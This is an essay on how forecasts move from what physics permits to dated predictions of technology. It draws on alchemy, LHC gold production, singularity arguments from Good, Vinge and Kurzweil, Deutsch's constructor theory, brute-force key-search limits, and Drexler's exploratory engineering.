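# From physical possibility to technological feasibility, and the singularity forecasts that depend on that step

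## The inference from physical law to working technology

Forecasts about the far future often start from what physics allows. As far as anyone knows, no law of nature forbids machines that assemble objects atom by atom, or computers more intelligent than their makers. Many writers conclude that someone will eventually build them, and some predict when. The best-known forecast of this kind is of a technological singularity, a period of technological change so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. In most versions, machines cause it by improving themselves or designing their successors.

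Much of the trouble with such forecasts comes from the word "possible", which can mean at least four things. A technology is *physically possible* if the laws of nature do not forbid it, whether or not anyone knows how to make it. It is *feasible in principle* if someone with the right knowledge and enough resources could build it, regardless of when. It is *technologically feasible* at a stated time if people could build and operate it with the knowledge, materials, tools and money they have then. It is *economically worthwhile* if it yields more than it costs, compared with other ways of getting the same thing. Technological feasibility and economic worth can change from one decade to the next without any change in the laws of nature.

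### Lead into gold

For hundreds of years, alchemists tried to turn lead into gold. Many of them, including Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton, were superb experimentalists, the historian of chemistry Lawrence Principe told Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*. They failed because they thought lead and gold were compounds that the right reaction could convert, when both are elements. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus. Turning lead into gold requires removing three protons from each lead nucleus.

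Nuclear physics permits turning lead into gold, and physicists have deliberately done something very close to it. In 1980, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory fired carbon and neon nuclei at nearly the speed of light into foils of bismuth, which has 83 protons. Some collisions removed four protons and left gold. The same process would work on lead, but gold is easier to separate from bismuth because bismuth has only one stable isotope. The team could identify the gold only by measuring the radiation from its unstable isotopes over a year. The collisions presumably also made stable gold, but too little to detect. Glenn Seaborg, the senior author, put the cost at more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce, when the market price was about $560.

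The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, makes gold from lead as a by-product. When two lead nuclei pass each other without touching, the electromagnetic field of one can knock protons and neutrons out of the other. The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV*, measured how often three protons came out together with at least one neutron. When the collider runs with lead, these emissions occur about as often as collisions in which two nuclei strike each other, which are the main subject of its research with heavy nuclei. The detectors do not register the gold, so physicists infer it from the protons.

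CERN's 2025 announcement of the result, *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, reports that the LHC's four main experiments created about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, with a combined mass of 29 picograms. That matches the calculated mass of 86 billion nuclei at about 203 atomic mass units each, which is 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ grams. At the peak rate for the ALICE collision point, 89,000 nuclei a second, producing one gram would take about a billion years. Nobody could collect the gold anyway, because most of the nuclei are unstable and all of them hit the beam pipe or the collimators within a fraction of a second.

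Whether turning lead into gold is technologically feasible in 2026 depends on how much gold is wanted. This method can certainly produce a few thousand short-lived nuclei, but it can't produce enough gold for a ring. Showing that trace amounts can be made is therefore not enough to predict industrial production.

Making gold from other elements could still become economical. *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025) proposes making it from mercury, which has one more proton than gold. A neutron with more than about 9 million electronvolts of energy can knock another neutron out of the isotope mercury-198, leaving mercury-197, which decays into stable gold with a half-life of 64 hours. Fission reactors supply almost no neutrons that fast, but the fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen,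 releases neutrons at 14.1 million electronvolts. A plant running on that reaction already needs a layer of neutron-multiplying material to breed its own tritium, and mercury could serve as that layer. In the paper's simulations, a plant yields about two tonnes of gold a year per gigawatt of heat, which would roughly double its revenue, though the gold would have to be stored for nearly 14 years before it could be shipped without a radioactive label.

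The authors work for a fusion company, Marathon Fusion, and their evidence is a computer model of an unbuilt plant. Their 1.5-gigawatt reference design holds 622 tonnes of mercury-198, an isotope that makes up a tenth of natural mercury, so filling one plant would mean processing more than 6,000 tonnes of the metal. The nuclear reaction itself is well established. In *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors*, Parisi and Azad (2026) credit the physicists Sherr, Bainbridge and Anderson with first observing it. They also value the world's extractable mercury at some $174 trillion as raw material for gold. That sum assumes gold stays at its present price, but the 1.5 million tonnes of mercury is nearly five times their figure for extractable gold, and a supply on that scale would lower the price. Making gold from mercury by the tonne is therefore physically possible and, if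 the calculations hold, feasible in principle. It is not technologically feasible in 2026, and whether it would be profitable is unknown.

### Five steps

The whole inference, from a remark about physics to a dated forecast, runs like this:

1. No known law forbids X.
2. The laws of nature, including any not yet discovered, really do permit X.
3. Someone with the right knowledge and enough resources could build X.
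4. Someone will acquire that knowledge and use it.
5. This will happen soon, or by a date read off a trend.

Each claim in the list implies the ones above it. If people build X by 2040, then somebody learned how, X was buildable, and X was physically possible. Forecasters reason from the top down, where each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own evidence. The uncertainty also compounds. Someone who is certain that no known law forbids X, and who gives each of the four later steps a 90 per cent chance, ends up with 66 per cent for the dated forecast. At 70 per cent a step, the figure is 24 per cent.

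People stop accepting the argument at different steps. "No known law forbids it" may mean that someone has checked carefully or only that nobody has looked, so a cautious physicist can accept step 1 and withhold judgement on step 2. An engineer may grant that nature permits an object and still doubt that any workable series of stages leads to it from existing tools. The physicist David Deutsch argues, by contrast, that only a law of physics or a lack of knowledge can prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that, unless technological development effectively ceases, civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is a version of step 4 without a date, so a person can believe it and still reject every forecast for this century.

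The meaning of "can" changes between step 3 and step 4. Step 3 assumes that the builder already has the right knowledge, while step 4 also requires a way to get it. A safe with a twenty-digit combination illustrates the difference. Anyone who knows the combination can open the safe in a minute, but someone who doesn't know it and tries one combination a second would need about three trillion years to try them all. A quick way to open the safe exists, but that does not imply that we can find it.

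Research usually gives more feedback than guessing the combination to a safe. Someone with nineteen of the twenty digits right can't tell how close they are, while the builders of a half-working engine can see what to fix. But partial success helps only if it leads toward the goal. The alchemists developed new medicines, pigments and laboratory techniques, all through chemistry. Turning other metals into gold requires changing their atomic nuclei, which chemical reactions can't do, so more skill or money spent on the same furnaces would not have produced gold.

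Optimists can also cite alchemy, since people did find a way to make gold once they had begun to study the nucleus. That is decent evidence that knowledge can grow until it covers problems that looked hopeless. It doesn't help predict when, because an alchemist in 1600 could not have worked out from what he knew whether the wait would be thirty years or three thousand. Even once the knowledge came, the other half of step 4 failed, because at Seaborg's price people had no reason to make gold.

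### What the singularity arguments take for granted

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to speak of a singularity in technological progress. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster progress that appeared to approach "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The term has since gained more meanings, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, cites a count of nine that overlap. The two main ones are the intelligence explosion and accelerating change.

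The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium. He argued that progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence would be much faster and would produce still greater intelligences at ever shorter intervals. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and thought that without it, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

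The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity comes from accelerating change, with no single machine needed to start it. In his account, each technology improves and then levels off, the next builds on it, and their combined progress is exponential. He expects this to lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

The two versions differ mathematically. Suppose the first machine needs two years to design its successor, the successor needs one year, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. An endless series of generations would then fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, which would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Physical limits would cut the series short, though possibly only after machines had gone far beyond any human mind. An exponential curve with a fixed doubling time is finite on every date, so a forecaster has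 to use some other standard to place the singularity on it.

Good's reasoning does not by itself establish the shrinking intervals, although he thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each machine could design a better one with gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, in which case the machines would improve for ever but level off about 21 per cent above the first. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore treats the explosion as a question about growth rates, asking how much more intelligence a mind gains when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself.

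The explosion argument also starts after somebody has built the first ultraintelligent machine, so it presupposes step 4 for that machine. Good wrote separately that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design one, but he didn't promise that they would gain this understanding. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't affect his conditional claim that such a machine would set off an explosion.

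Vinge relies on every step of this inference. He could cite some expert agreement for the early steps. In 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on building a machine that thinks, and the participants generally agreed that minds can exist on non-biological hardware. They disagreed about how much computing power a brain represents. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it, most expected parity in ten to forty years, and a minority suspected a shortfall of up to ten orders of magnitude. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

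Vinge moves from step 3 to step 4 in one sentence: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argues that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that a country that bans it only lets someone else get there first. This is a serious argument that people will build what they know how to build, but it doesn't show that they will learn how. Vinge partly concedes this a few lines earlier, where he writes that if the brain really outperforms the hardware by ten orders of magnitude, the singularity might never come, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work and the hardware curves would level off. In that case nobody would build a thinking machine, even though no physical law forbids one. So "can happen" has to mean "lies within our reach", and Vinge is assuming the part of step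 4 that most needs an argument.

Kurzweil relies on step 5 and infers step 4 from it. If the overall curve continues, somebody must keep finding whatever sustains it, so he need not say who or how. Vinge reasoned similarly in 1983. Fisher and Severini recount that he was surer of the event than of the process behind it, which he called "not important". They class both Vinge and Kurzweil as "strong" believers, who think the transformation is inevitable, and Bostrom as a "weak" one, who thinks it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

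Another reason the singularity keeps coming up in arguments about physical possibility is that superhuman machines, once they exist, are supposed to work out how to build every other technology. Vinge expected developments that people had placed a million years away, if they came at all, to arrive within the next century. On this view, the gap between a technology being possible and our being able to work out how to build it comes from the limits of human researchers, and the single invention of superhuman machines would close it.

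Critics may be claiming either that a singularity is impossible or that the argument for one fails, and these claims require very different evidence. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, whom Vinge cites as the standard opponents of machine minds, come close to the first claim, and they have to show that something in the nature of minds or machines rules a singularity out. Critics who make the second claim need to find only one faulty step in the argument, and the forecast may still come true for reasons nobody has given. Fisher and Severini describe sceptics as people who doubt that AI "can or will" live up to expectations, which covers both groups.

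A critic in 1700 could correctly have told the alchemists that their theory of metals was wrong, but would have been mistaken to add that lead can never become gold. The alchemists could fairly have responded to that second claim by asking which law forbade it. The same question does not answer a critic who says only that the argument fails, because it returns to step 1, which that critic never disputed.

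## Deutsch's argument that only physical law or missing knowledge can stop a technology

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, argues from step 2, what the laws of nature permit, to step 3, what someone could build. In his 2011 book, which *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* excerpts at length, he divides all conceivable physical transformations into those that the laws of nature forbid and those that are "achievable, given the right knowledge". In his view, then, only missing knowledge can stop a technology that the laws allow.

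Deutsch argues by contradiction. Suppose a transformation breaks no law of nature, yet nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew. Every attempt would fail, at any time and place and by any method, so the failure would be a regularity in nature. He holds that such regularities have explanations, and that the explanation of this one would have to be a law or follow from one. A law would then forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption.

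A critic can dispute the premise about explanations. Some philosophers think laws of nature only summarize what happens, and on their view a universal failure might have no explanation. Deutsch rejects that view of laws. The words "whatever they knew" also narrow the argument, because they exclude every obstacle that more knowledge would remove. For Deutsch, those obstacles include most shortages of money and equipment.

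Deutsch applies the claim to transformations carried out "in a given time with given resources". Lifting a one-tonne load by a kilometre, for instance, takes at least 9.8 million joules, so conservation of energy forbids doing it with 5 million, but no law forbids doing it with 15 million. Whether something is possible therefore depends on the time and resources allowed. If no law rules out building a fusion power station in five years for a billion dollars, then on his view there is knowledge that would enable people to do so.

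### Possible tasks

Deutsch has since tried to build this division into physics. Physicists usually start from the state of the world at one time and calculate what happens next. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch proposed a deeper starting point, a theory of which transformations can be caused and which cannot. In *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014), he and Chiara Marletto make this their first principle, conjecturing that every other law of physics can be expressed entirely in terms of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why.

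A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and keep its ability to cause it again. Chemical catalysts and car factories come close to being constructors. A task is a set of permitted inputs, each paired with the outputs that count as success. Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well the performer could retain its ability to do so. Real factories make some faulty goods and gradually wear out, but their task still counts as possible if no law sets such a limit on how good a factory could be.

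By this standard, showing that a task is possible requires an argument that better and better constructors for it could exist. It isn't enough that the result can sometimes happen. Deutsch points out that the random jostling of atoms does assemble car parts into cars, but at an extremely low rate, and that rusting and other processes are far quicker. The Large Hadron Collider is a very bad constructor for turning lead into gold, because it makes only traces of short-lived gold.

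A task's description must include everything the machine uses up. A machine that stops when its battery runs down can't count as a constructor, because its last run leaves it unable to do the job again. The machine without its battery may count if the task's inputs include a charged battery. This rule prevents an inventor from passing off a device with a hidden power supply as a perpetual motion machine.

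Knowing that a task is impossible can save people a lot of work. An engineer might explain why a perpetual motion machine fails by saying that one axle exerts too little torque, or by citing the conservation of energy. Deutsch notes that both explanations are true, but that an inventor who understood only the first could waste years modifying the machine.

It is much harder to show that a task is possible before anyone has done it. Deutsch lists several long-running disputes of this kind, including those over controlled fusion, universal quantum computers and machines that would assemble objects from molecules. Another is over how long Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, can continue. He thinks the participants have relied more on intuition than on science. Existing physics can rule a task out, but it can't show that a task is possible until somebody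 has designed a constructor for it. In *Physics, Philosophy and Quantum Technology*, a talk from a time when he knew of no working quantum computer, Deutsch compared the two sides of the quantum computer dispute to glove puppets arguing "oh yes we can" and "oh no you can't". He suspected that engineers would build a quantum computer before theorists could settle the matter by argument.

Constructor theory is supposed to fill this gap with principles that require certain tasks to be possible, so that even an undiscovered law could not forbid them. One candidate is the composition principle, which says that if several tasks are possible, and the outputs of each are acceptable inputs for the next, then the whole network of tasks is possible. Showing that each stage of a manufacturing process is possible would then show that the whole process is. Deutsch presents the principle as a guess that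 may be only approximately true. *Ruliology* (2023), a study of the physicist Stephen Wolfram's work on computation, remarks in passing that the exact nature of the possibilities in constructor theory still needs to be worked out. So an enthusiast for some unbuilt machine can't yet use the theory to get from step 1 to step 2. Deutsch's argument supports, at most, the move from step 2 to step 3.

### Knowledge that nobody can get

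Deutsch claims that nothing except physical law can permanently stop people from solving a problem. Stated briefly, this can sound like the tautology that people can solve a problem if they know how to solve it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay that compares his ideas with those of a movement devoted to forecasting and probabilistic reasoning, raises this objection and answers that the claim is about which barriers can be permanent. Many serious thinkers have disagreed with Deutsch about that. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that the universe is stranger than people can suppose, and the philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that consciousness may be a problem our minds can't solve.

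Deutsch answers them with an argument from the theory of computation. A universal computer can simulate any physical object, given enough memory and time. He argues that people are universal in a similar way, so they can create and understand any kind of explanation. He adds that a realm beyond understanding could not be isolated, because events there would affect things that we do try to explain.

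One objection is that the right knowledge might exist only in principle, with no way for anyone to get it. The Wolf Report's *David Deutsch*, a defence of the argument by a mathematician and engineer, replies that knowledge is unobtainable only if the laws of nature prevent us from gaining it, and gives detailed knowledge of the future as an example. Deutsch takes the same position in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with Horgan, saying that only the laws of physics can pose an insurmountable obstacle to creating knowledge.

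That reply keeps the claim from being empty, but the claim now contains two claims that need separate support. The first, that the right knowledge would be enough to build the technology, follows almost directly from what Deutsch means by a law. The second, that people could create this knowledge, needs its own argument because finding things out takes time, energy and memory. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* describes memory and processing speed as limits that one can always raise by adding more, but some problems need more of both than is available.

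### Accidents and costs

Deutsch accepts that people may never perform a possible task just because of how events happen to turn out, which he would call an accidental regularity. For example, a civilisation might die out a century before it would have learned to build some machine, but the machine would still have been possible.

*A Note on Constructor-Theoretic 'Possibility'* (2025), a blog post sympathetic to constructor theory, argues that the starting state of the universe may rule things out even where the laws don't. In quantum theory a vector represents the state of the universe, and every vector has others at right angles to it. The post concludes that some conceivable states could never follow from the one our universe started in. If so, there could be transformations that can never be achieved, even though no law forbids them and no knowledge is missing.

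The blogger also gives their understanding of Deutsch's reply. Deutsch believes that quantum theory describes an enormous number of parallel histories, so even if the starting state excluded one particular planet-sized bust of Napoleon, he expects some history to contain a very similar one. He argues that anyone who thinks the starting state excluded all such busts is claiming to have found a regularity in nature, and should be able to name a problem that the claim solves. The blogger responds that a starting state that allowed a version of every possible task would also be a regularity.

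I don't think either side settles the question, because each asks the other for an explanation that nobody has. Deutsch's reply also depends on parallel histories, which he admits most physicists don't accept, and a bust in another history doesn't help someone who wants one in this history. The objection does show a gap in the proof, but it gives engineers little reason to worry, because the post gives no example of a useful technology that the starting state excludes.

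Deutsch treats a lack of wealth as a local difficulty, like a lack of knowledge, and defines wealth as the set of transformations that someone could perform without learning anything new. The Wolf Report applies this to climate change. People know several ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air but don't know how to do it cheaply. None of these methods is near its physical limits, so the difference between a costly method and a cheap one is just more knowledge.

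This reasoning works when a task now takes far more resources than the physical minimum. When the minimum is high, knowledge can't reduce it. Deutsch's example is turning hydrogen into gold. If the gold is to weigh more than the hydrogen did, the extra mass has to come from energy, and by E = mc² each extra gram takes at least 9 × 10¹³ joules, or 25 million kilowatt-hours. For a fixed amount of gold, one could plot the hydrogen supplied against the energy supplied and draw a line between the combinations that permit the task and those that don't, which would also show the least energy needed for each amount of hydrogen. Once the available resources are specified as part of the task, the question of how much the task requires becomes a question of whether it is possible.

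### The cost of finding a key

Creating knowledge is a physical process, so Deutsch's division must apply to it too. He agrees, and writes that explaining how almost any transformation could happen means explaining how people might create the necessary knowledge and use it. But finding a piece of knowledge and using it can require very different amounts of resources.

Suppose an electronic lock opens only for one key, a string of 256 binary digits. Anyone who has the key can open the lock at once, but someone with no clue to it faces 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷. Trying every combination on the safe with a twenty-digit combination would take trillions of years, and trying every key to this lock would take an enormous amount of energy as well as time.

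The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At 3 kelvins, just above the temperature of deep space, that comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules. If the search erases one bit for each key it tries, then trying them all takes

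1.16 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.87 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules.

The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules in its ten-billion-year life, so a full search would need the lifetime output of some 28 billion Suns. On average, the search would find the right key halfway through, which would still take the output of about 14 billion Suns.

Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and a computer does not have to erase any. Deutsch notes that any computation becomes reversible if an additional system carries away the waste information. A perfectly reversible machine could therefore search without dissipating this minimum energy, but it would still have to try the keys. A trillion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would take about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years.

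A quantum computer running the search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 would need only about 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps, roughly the square root of the number of keys. At one erased bit per step, Landauer's minimum falls to 8 × 10¹⁵ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station supplies in three months. Time then becomes the obstacle, because the steps must run one after another. At a billion steps a second, they would take more than 8 × 10²¹ years, and dividing the keys among a hundred machines would make the search only ten times faster.

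Both calculations assume that the attacker can only guess and check, but other methods could take far less work. A flaw in a cipher's mathematics might let the attacker find the key with a modest calculation, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use are free of such flaws. The attacker might also find the key written down or bypass the encryption altogether.

Suppose, though, that this lock has no flaw. Opening it is then a possible task, because a machine with the right key stored inside it would open it every time. Finding the key to any lock of this kind is an impossible task if the searcher has no clues and only the Sun's energy to power guesses that each erase a bit. The search would have about one chance in 28 billion of succeeding. Deutsch can accept both conclusions because he counts the resources as part of the task. But then a feat can be "achievable, given the right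 knowledge" while people who start without that knowledge have practically no hope of achieving it.

Constructor theory does account for what must happen before a constructor exists. Deutsch uses the word "pharaonic" for the version of a task that includes making the constructor and gathering the materials, after the biblical pharaoh who ordered his slaves to find their own materials for bricks. A task counts as possible only if some chain of possible transformations leads from naturally occurring things to a constructor for it. This excludes a machine that could go on existing but nobody could ever build. It doesn't seem to exclude the machine with the right key stored inside it. Some chain of ordinary manufacturing steps ends in that machine, just as other chains end in machines with the wrong keys, and the builders can't tell which chain to follow.

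Computer scientists have spent half a century studying this kind of gap. In the 1930s they asked which problems a computer could solve at all. Aaronson (2011) observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that almost every problem people care about turned out to be solvable, so the question became how much time and memory the solution takes. A difference between ten seconds and twenty could be left to engineers, but Aaronson argues that the differences are often so large that they amount to differences in kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

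His best example for this purpose comes from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Mathematicians had already shown that no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical question. Gödel asked instead whether a given statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can answer that by checking every string up to that length, but for strings of 1,000 binary digits there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to check. Aaronson remarks that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. The procedure is therefore useless in practice, even though it is guaranteed to find such a proof if one exists.

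Gödel also saw that there might be a much faster method, and nobody has proved that there isn't. This question is now known as the P versus NP problem. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. If the two classes were the same, a computer could efficiently find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Nearly all specialists assume that the classes differ.

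Deutsch objects that this theory counts abstract steps and units of memory rather than the mass, energy and time that a computation actually uses. Aaronson also concedes that the line between efficient and inefficient methods is rough, since a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but would be hopeless in practice. Neither point shows that finding a design is as easy as checking one. Saying that the right knowledge would make a technology work means that a correct design would pass the test, but it doesn't follow that anyone can find that design with the resources they have.

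The lock shows that moving from step 3 to step 4 requires evidence about the search, such as how quickly the number of possibilities grows. Like the safe, it is an extreme case, and it can't show that any particular technology is out of reach.

### Why Deutsch can't supply a date

Deutsch rejects step 5 for a reason he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. It follows that nobody can predict the course of history either.

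Deutsch says much the same in *The Beginning of Infinity*. A person who plays Russian roulette doesn't know what will happen but knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Deutsch writes that we know neither for the future of civilisation, because people haven't yet created the knowledge that will shape it. According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, he separates prediction, which reasons from present knowledge, from prophecy, which fails because nobody can imagine future knowledge. One of his examples of prophecy is Thomas Malthus's forecast that population would outrun food, which couldn't allow for what later generations would learn about growing it.

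Popper's argument is stronger against forecasts of what people will discover than against forecasts that they will discover something. A person can predict that a product will keep getting cheaper without knowing which inventions will lower its price, and may be right. According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, Deutsch would probably answer that a past rate is no evidence by itself, and that the forecaster also has to explain why the rate should continue despite discoveries nobody can foresee. That demand is fair, but a forecaster who meets it can still offer a date.

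Deutsch's argument doesn't establish step 4 either. He holds that problems are soluble, which doesn't mean that people will solve them, and The Wolf Report acknowledges that nobody knows how long it will take to gain the necessary knowledge or whether it will come in time. Bostrom's conjecture that civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability is a prediction about what people will do, so it needs other support.

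Deutsch doesn't always follow his own advice. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his book as saying that people will cure illness and old age soon, "certainly within the next few lifetimes". That forecast sets a date, though a loose one, and depends on medical knowledge that doesn't exist yet. The essay also suggests that he may object most loudly to gloomy forecasts.

Deutsch has been more careful about when machines will think. Since a universal computer can simulate anything a brain does, he is sure that a program could create new explanations as people do. But in 2011 he rated progress towards such a program since Alan Turing's 1950 paper as "nil". He thought it would take a philosophical breakthrough, a theory of how brains create explanations, which could come at any time or not for a very long time. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* finds that the book underrated how far AI would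 advance over the following decade. By Popper's argument, that kind of surprise can upset a sceptic's expectations as easily as an enthusiast's.

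## Showing by calculation that an unbuilt machine could work

Deutsch thinks that existing physics can't show a machine to be possible until somebody has designed it. But the machine doesn't have to be built. Engineers routinely calculate that a bridge will carry its traffic before anyone builds it. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the word "nanotechnology", applies the same practice to machines that nobody yet has the tools to make. He calls this exploratory engineering, and used to call it theoretical applied science. When it succeeds, it moves a machine from step 2, physical possibility, to step 3, feasibility in principle.

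### Lower bounds on future machines

Exploratory engineers, as LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* (2010) explains, design things to learn what a future manufacturing process could produce. Unlike ordinary engineers, who design things to make them, they can't build a prototype and see whether it breaks, so they need other grounds for trusting their designs.

The engineers start by using only physics that experiments have thoroughly confirmed. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay that defends the method, gives two examples of ideas that fail this test. Wormholes depend on physical theory that is too new, and a dramatic breakthrough in weather forecasting would depend on scientific discoveries that nobody has made. The engineers then choose a design that is easy to analyse, even if it is clumsy. For instance, they prefer a stiff rod to a flexible chain because they can predict what the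 rod will do.

Next they add a wide safety margin. If they calculate that a device could perform 100 million operations a second, they might assume only 1 million. The lower figure holds as long as the calculation is off by less than a factor of a hundred. They then claim a lower bound, that people with the right tools could build something at least this good. This claim would still be true if future machines looked nothing like the design and performed far better.

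A margin protects against inaccurate numbers, but it may not protect against an effect that the designer left out. If two parts would weld together on contact, running the machine at a hundredth of its speed won't help. The reliability of an exploratory design therefore depends on how completely the designer has identified what could go wrong.

Confidence that a machine could work should also rise with the number of alternative designs and fall with the number of essential parts. An engineer needs only one design that works. If five designs each have an even chance, the chance that at least one works is 97 per cent. But every essential part of a machine has to work. If a machine has 100 such parts, and each is 99 per cent likely to perform as calculated, the chance that they all do is only 37 per cent. Both figures assume that the risks are independent, which they aren't if all the designs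 or parts rely on the same doubtful assumption.

The method does not show how to make the machine, what it would cost or when anyone will build it. Drexler, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), compares this position with that of early twentieth-century rocket designers. They understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, but nobody yet had the metalworking techniques and engineering expertise to build the rockets.

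### The rocket equation

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published calculations showing that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach space. A rocket gains speed by throwing exhaust backwards. When a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass d*m* at speed *v*ₑ, its own speed rises by *v*ₑ d*m*/*m*. Adding up these gains over the whole burn gives the rocket equation,

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

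where Δ*v* is the total gain in speed, *m*₀ is the mass of the fuelled rocket and *m*₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone.

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, and a rocket loses roughly 1.6 kilometres a second to gravity and air resistance, so reaching orbit requires a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The ratio of fuelled to empty mass must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. Of every 100 tonnes on the launch pad, 88 have to be propellant, which leaves 12 for the tanks, engines, instruments and cargo.

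Whether 12 tonnes is enough depends on how light the tanks and engines are. If they weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, they take up 9 tonnes and leave 3 for everything else. If they weigh 15 per cent as much, they come to 13 tonnes, and the rocket can't reach orbit even without a cargo. Dropping empty tanks on the way up solves this. If two stages each supply half the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only 2.9, and a 100-tonne rocket with the heavier tanks and engines can put about 6 tonnes into orbit.

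This kind of calculation gives a limit on the structure's weight that an engineer can compare with the strength of known metals, so it shows much more than that no physical law forbids spaceflight. For this reason, a review of Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* on the website Fourmilab calls Tsiolkovsky's work a masterpiece of exploratory engineering. The review credits him with a multistage design by 1903, although his main work on multistage rockets, which he called rocket trains, dates from 1929.

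Tsiolkovsky did not know how to build the engines, fuel tanks, guidance systems or launch sites. In 1926 Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket for about two and a half seconds. Engineers still had to learn how to keep an engine from melting in its own flame, how to pump tonnes of propellant a minute into it, and how to steer. The German V-2 missile of the 1940s combined solutions to all three problems. The much larger Soviet R-7 put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, an interval nobody could have worked out from the rocket equation.

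The R-7 burned kerosene, which produces an exhaust of about 3 kilometres a second, slower than hydrogen's. A single-stage rocket with that exhaust would have to be 96 per cent propellant to reach orbit, so the R-7 dropped four boosters on its way up. Tsiolkovsky was right that chemical rockets could reach orbit, although the first one to do so burned a different fuel from the one in this example.

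Rockets make exploratory engineering look better, however, because people picked the example after rockets had worked. A fair test would also count careful designs that failed for reasons nobody foresaw. Drexler's early work on solar sails, thin sheets pushed through space by sunlight, is another apparent success. In *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*, the historian McCray (2015) recalls that for Drexler the method meant "designing things that we can't yet build". McCray was writing as the Planetary Society prepared to launch a small solar sail.

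### Factories that would build with atoms

Drexler mainly uses the method to try to show that factories could build large objects from individually placed atoms and molecules, which is a much harder test. He now calls this atomically precise manufacturing, though many people still call it molecular manufacturing.

The physicist Richard Feynman had raised the idea in his 1959 talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) recounts that he imagined using remote-controlled hands to make hands a quarter of their size, using those to make hands a sixteenth of the original size, and so on. Fifteen rounds would shrink a ten-centimetre hand to about the width of an atom. Feynman said that, as far as he could see, the principles of physics didn't rule out moving atoms one by one. He had no worked-out design, so he established little beyond step 1.

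Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting with molecules instead. Proteins already serve as motors, pumps and cables in living cells, where a molecular machine called the ribosome makes them. If chemists could design proteins to order, Drexler argued, they could build machinery that held reactive molecules in exact positions, and use it to build devices that no cell could make. Chemists have since learned to design proteins, which was the first step on his route.

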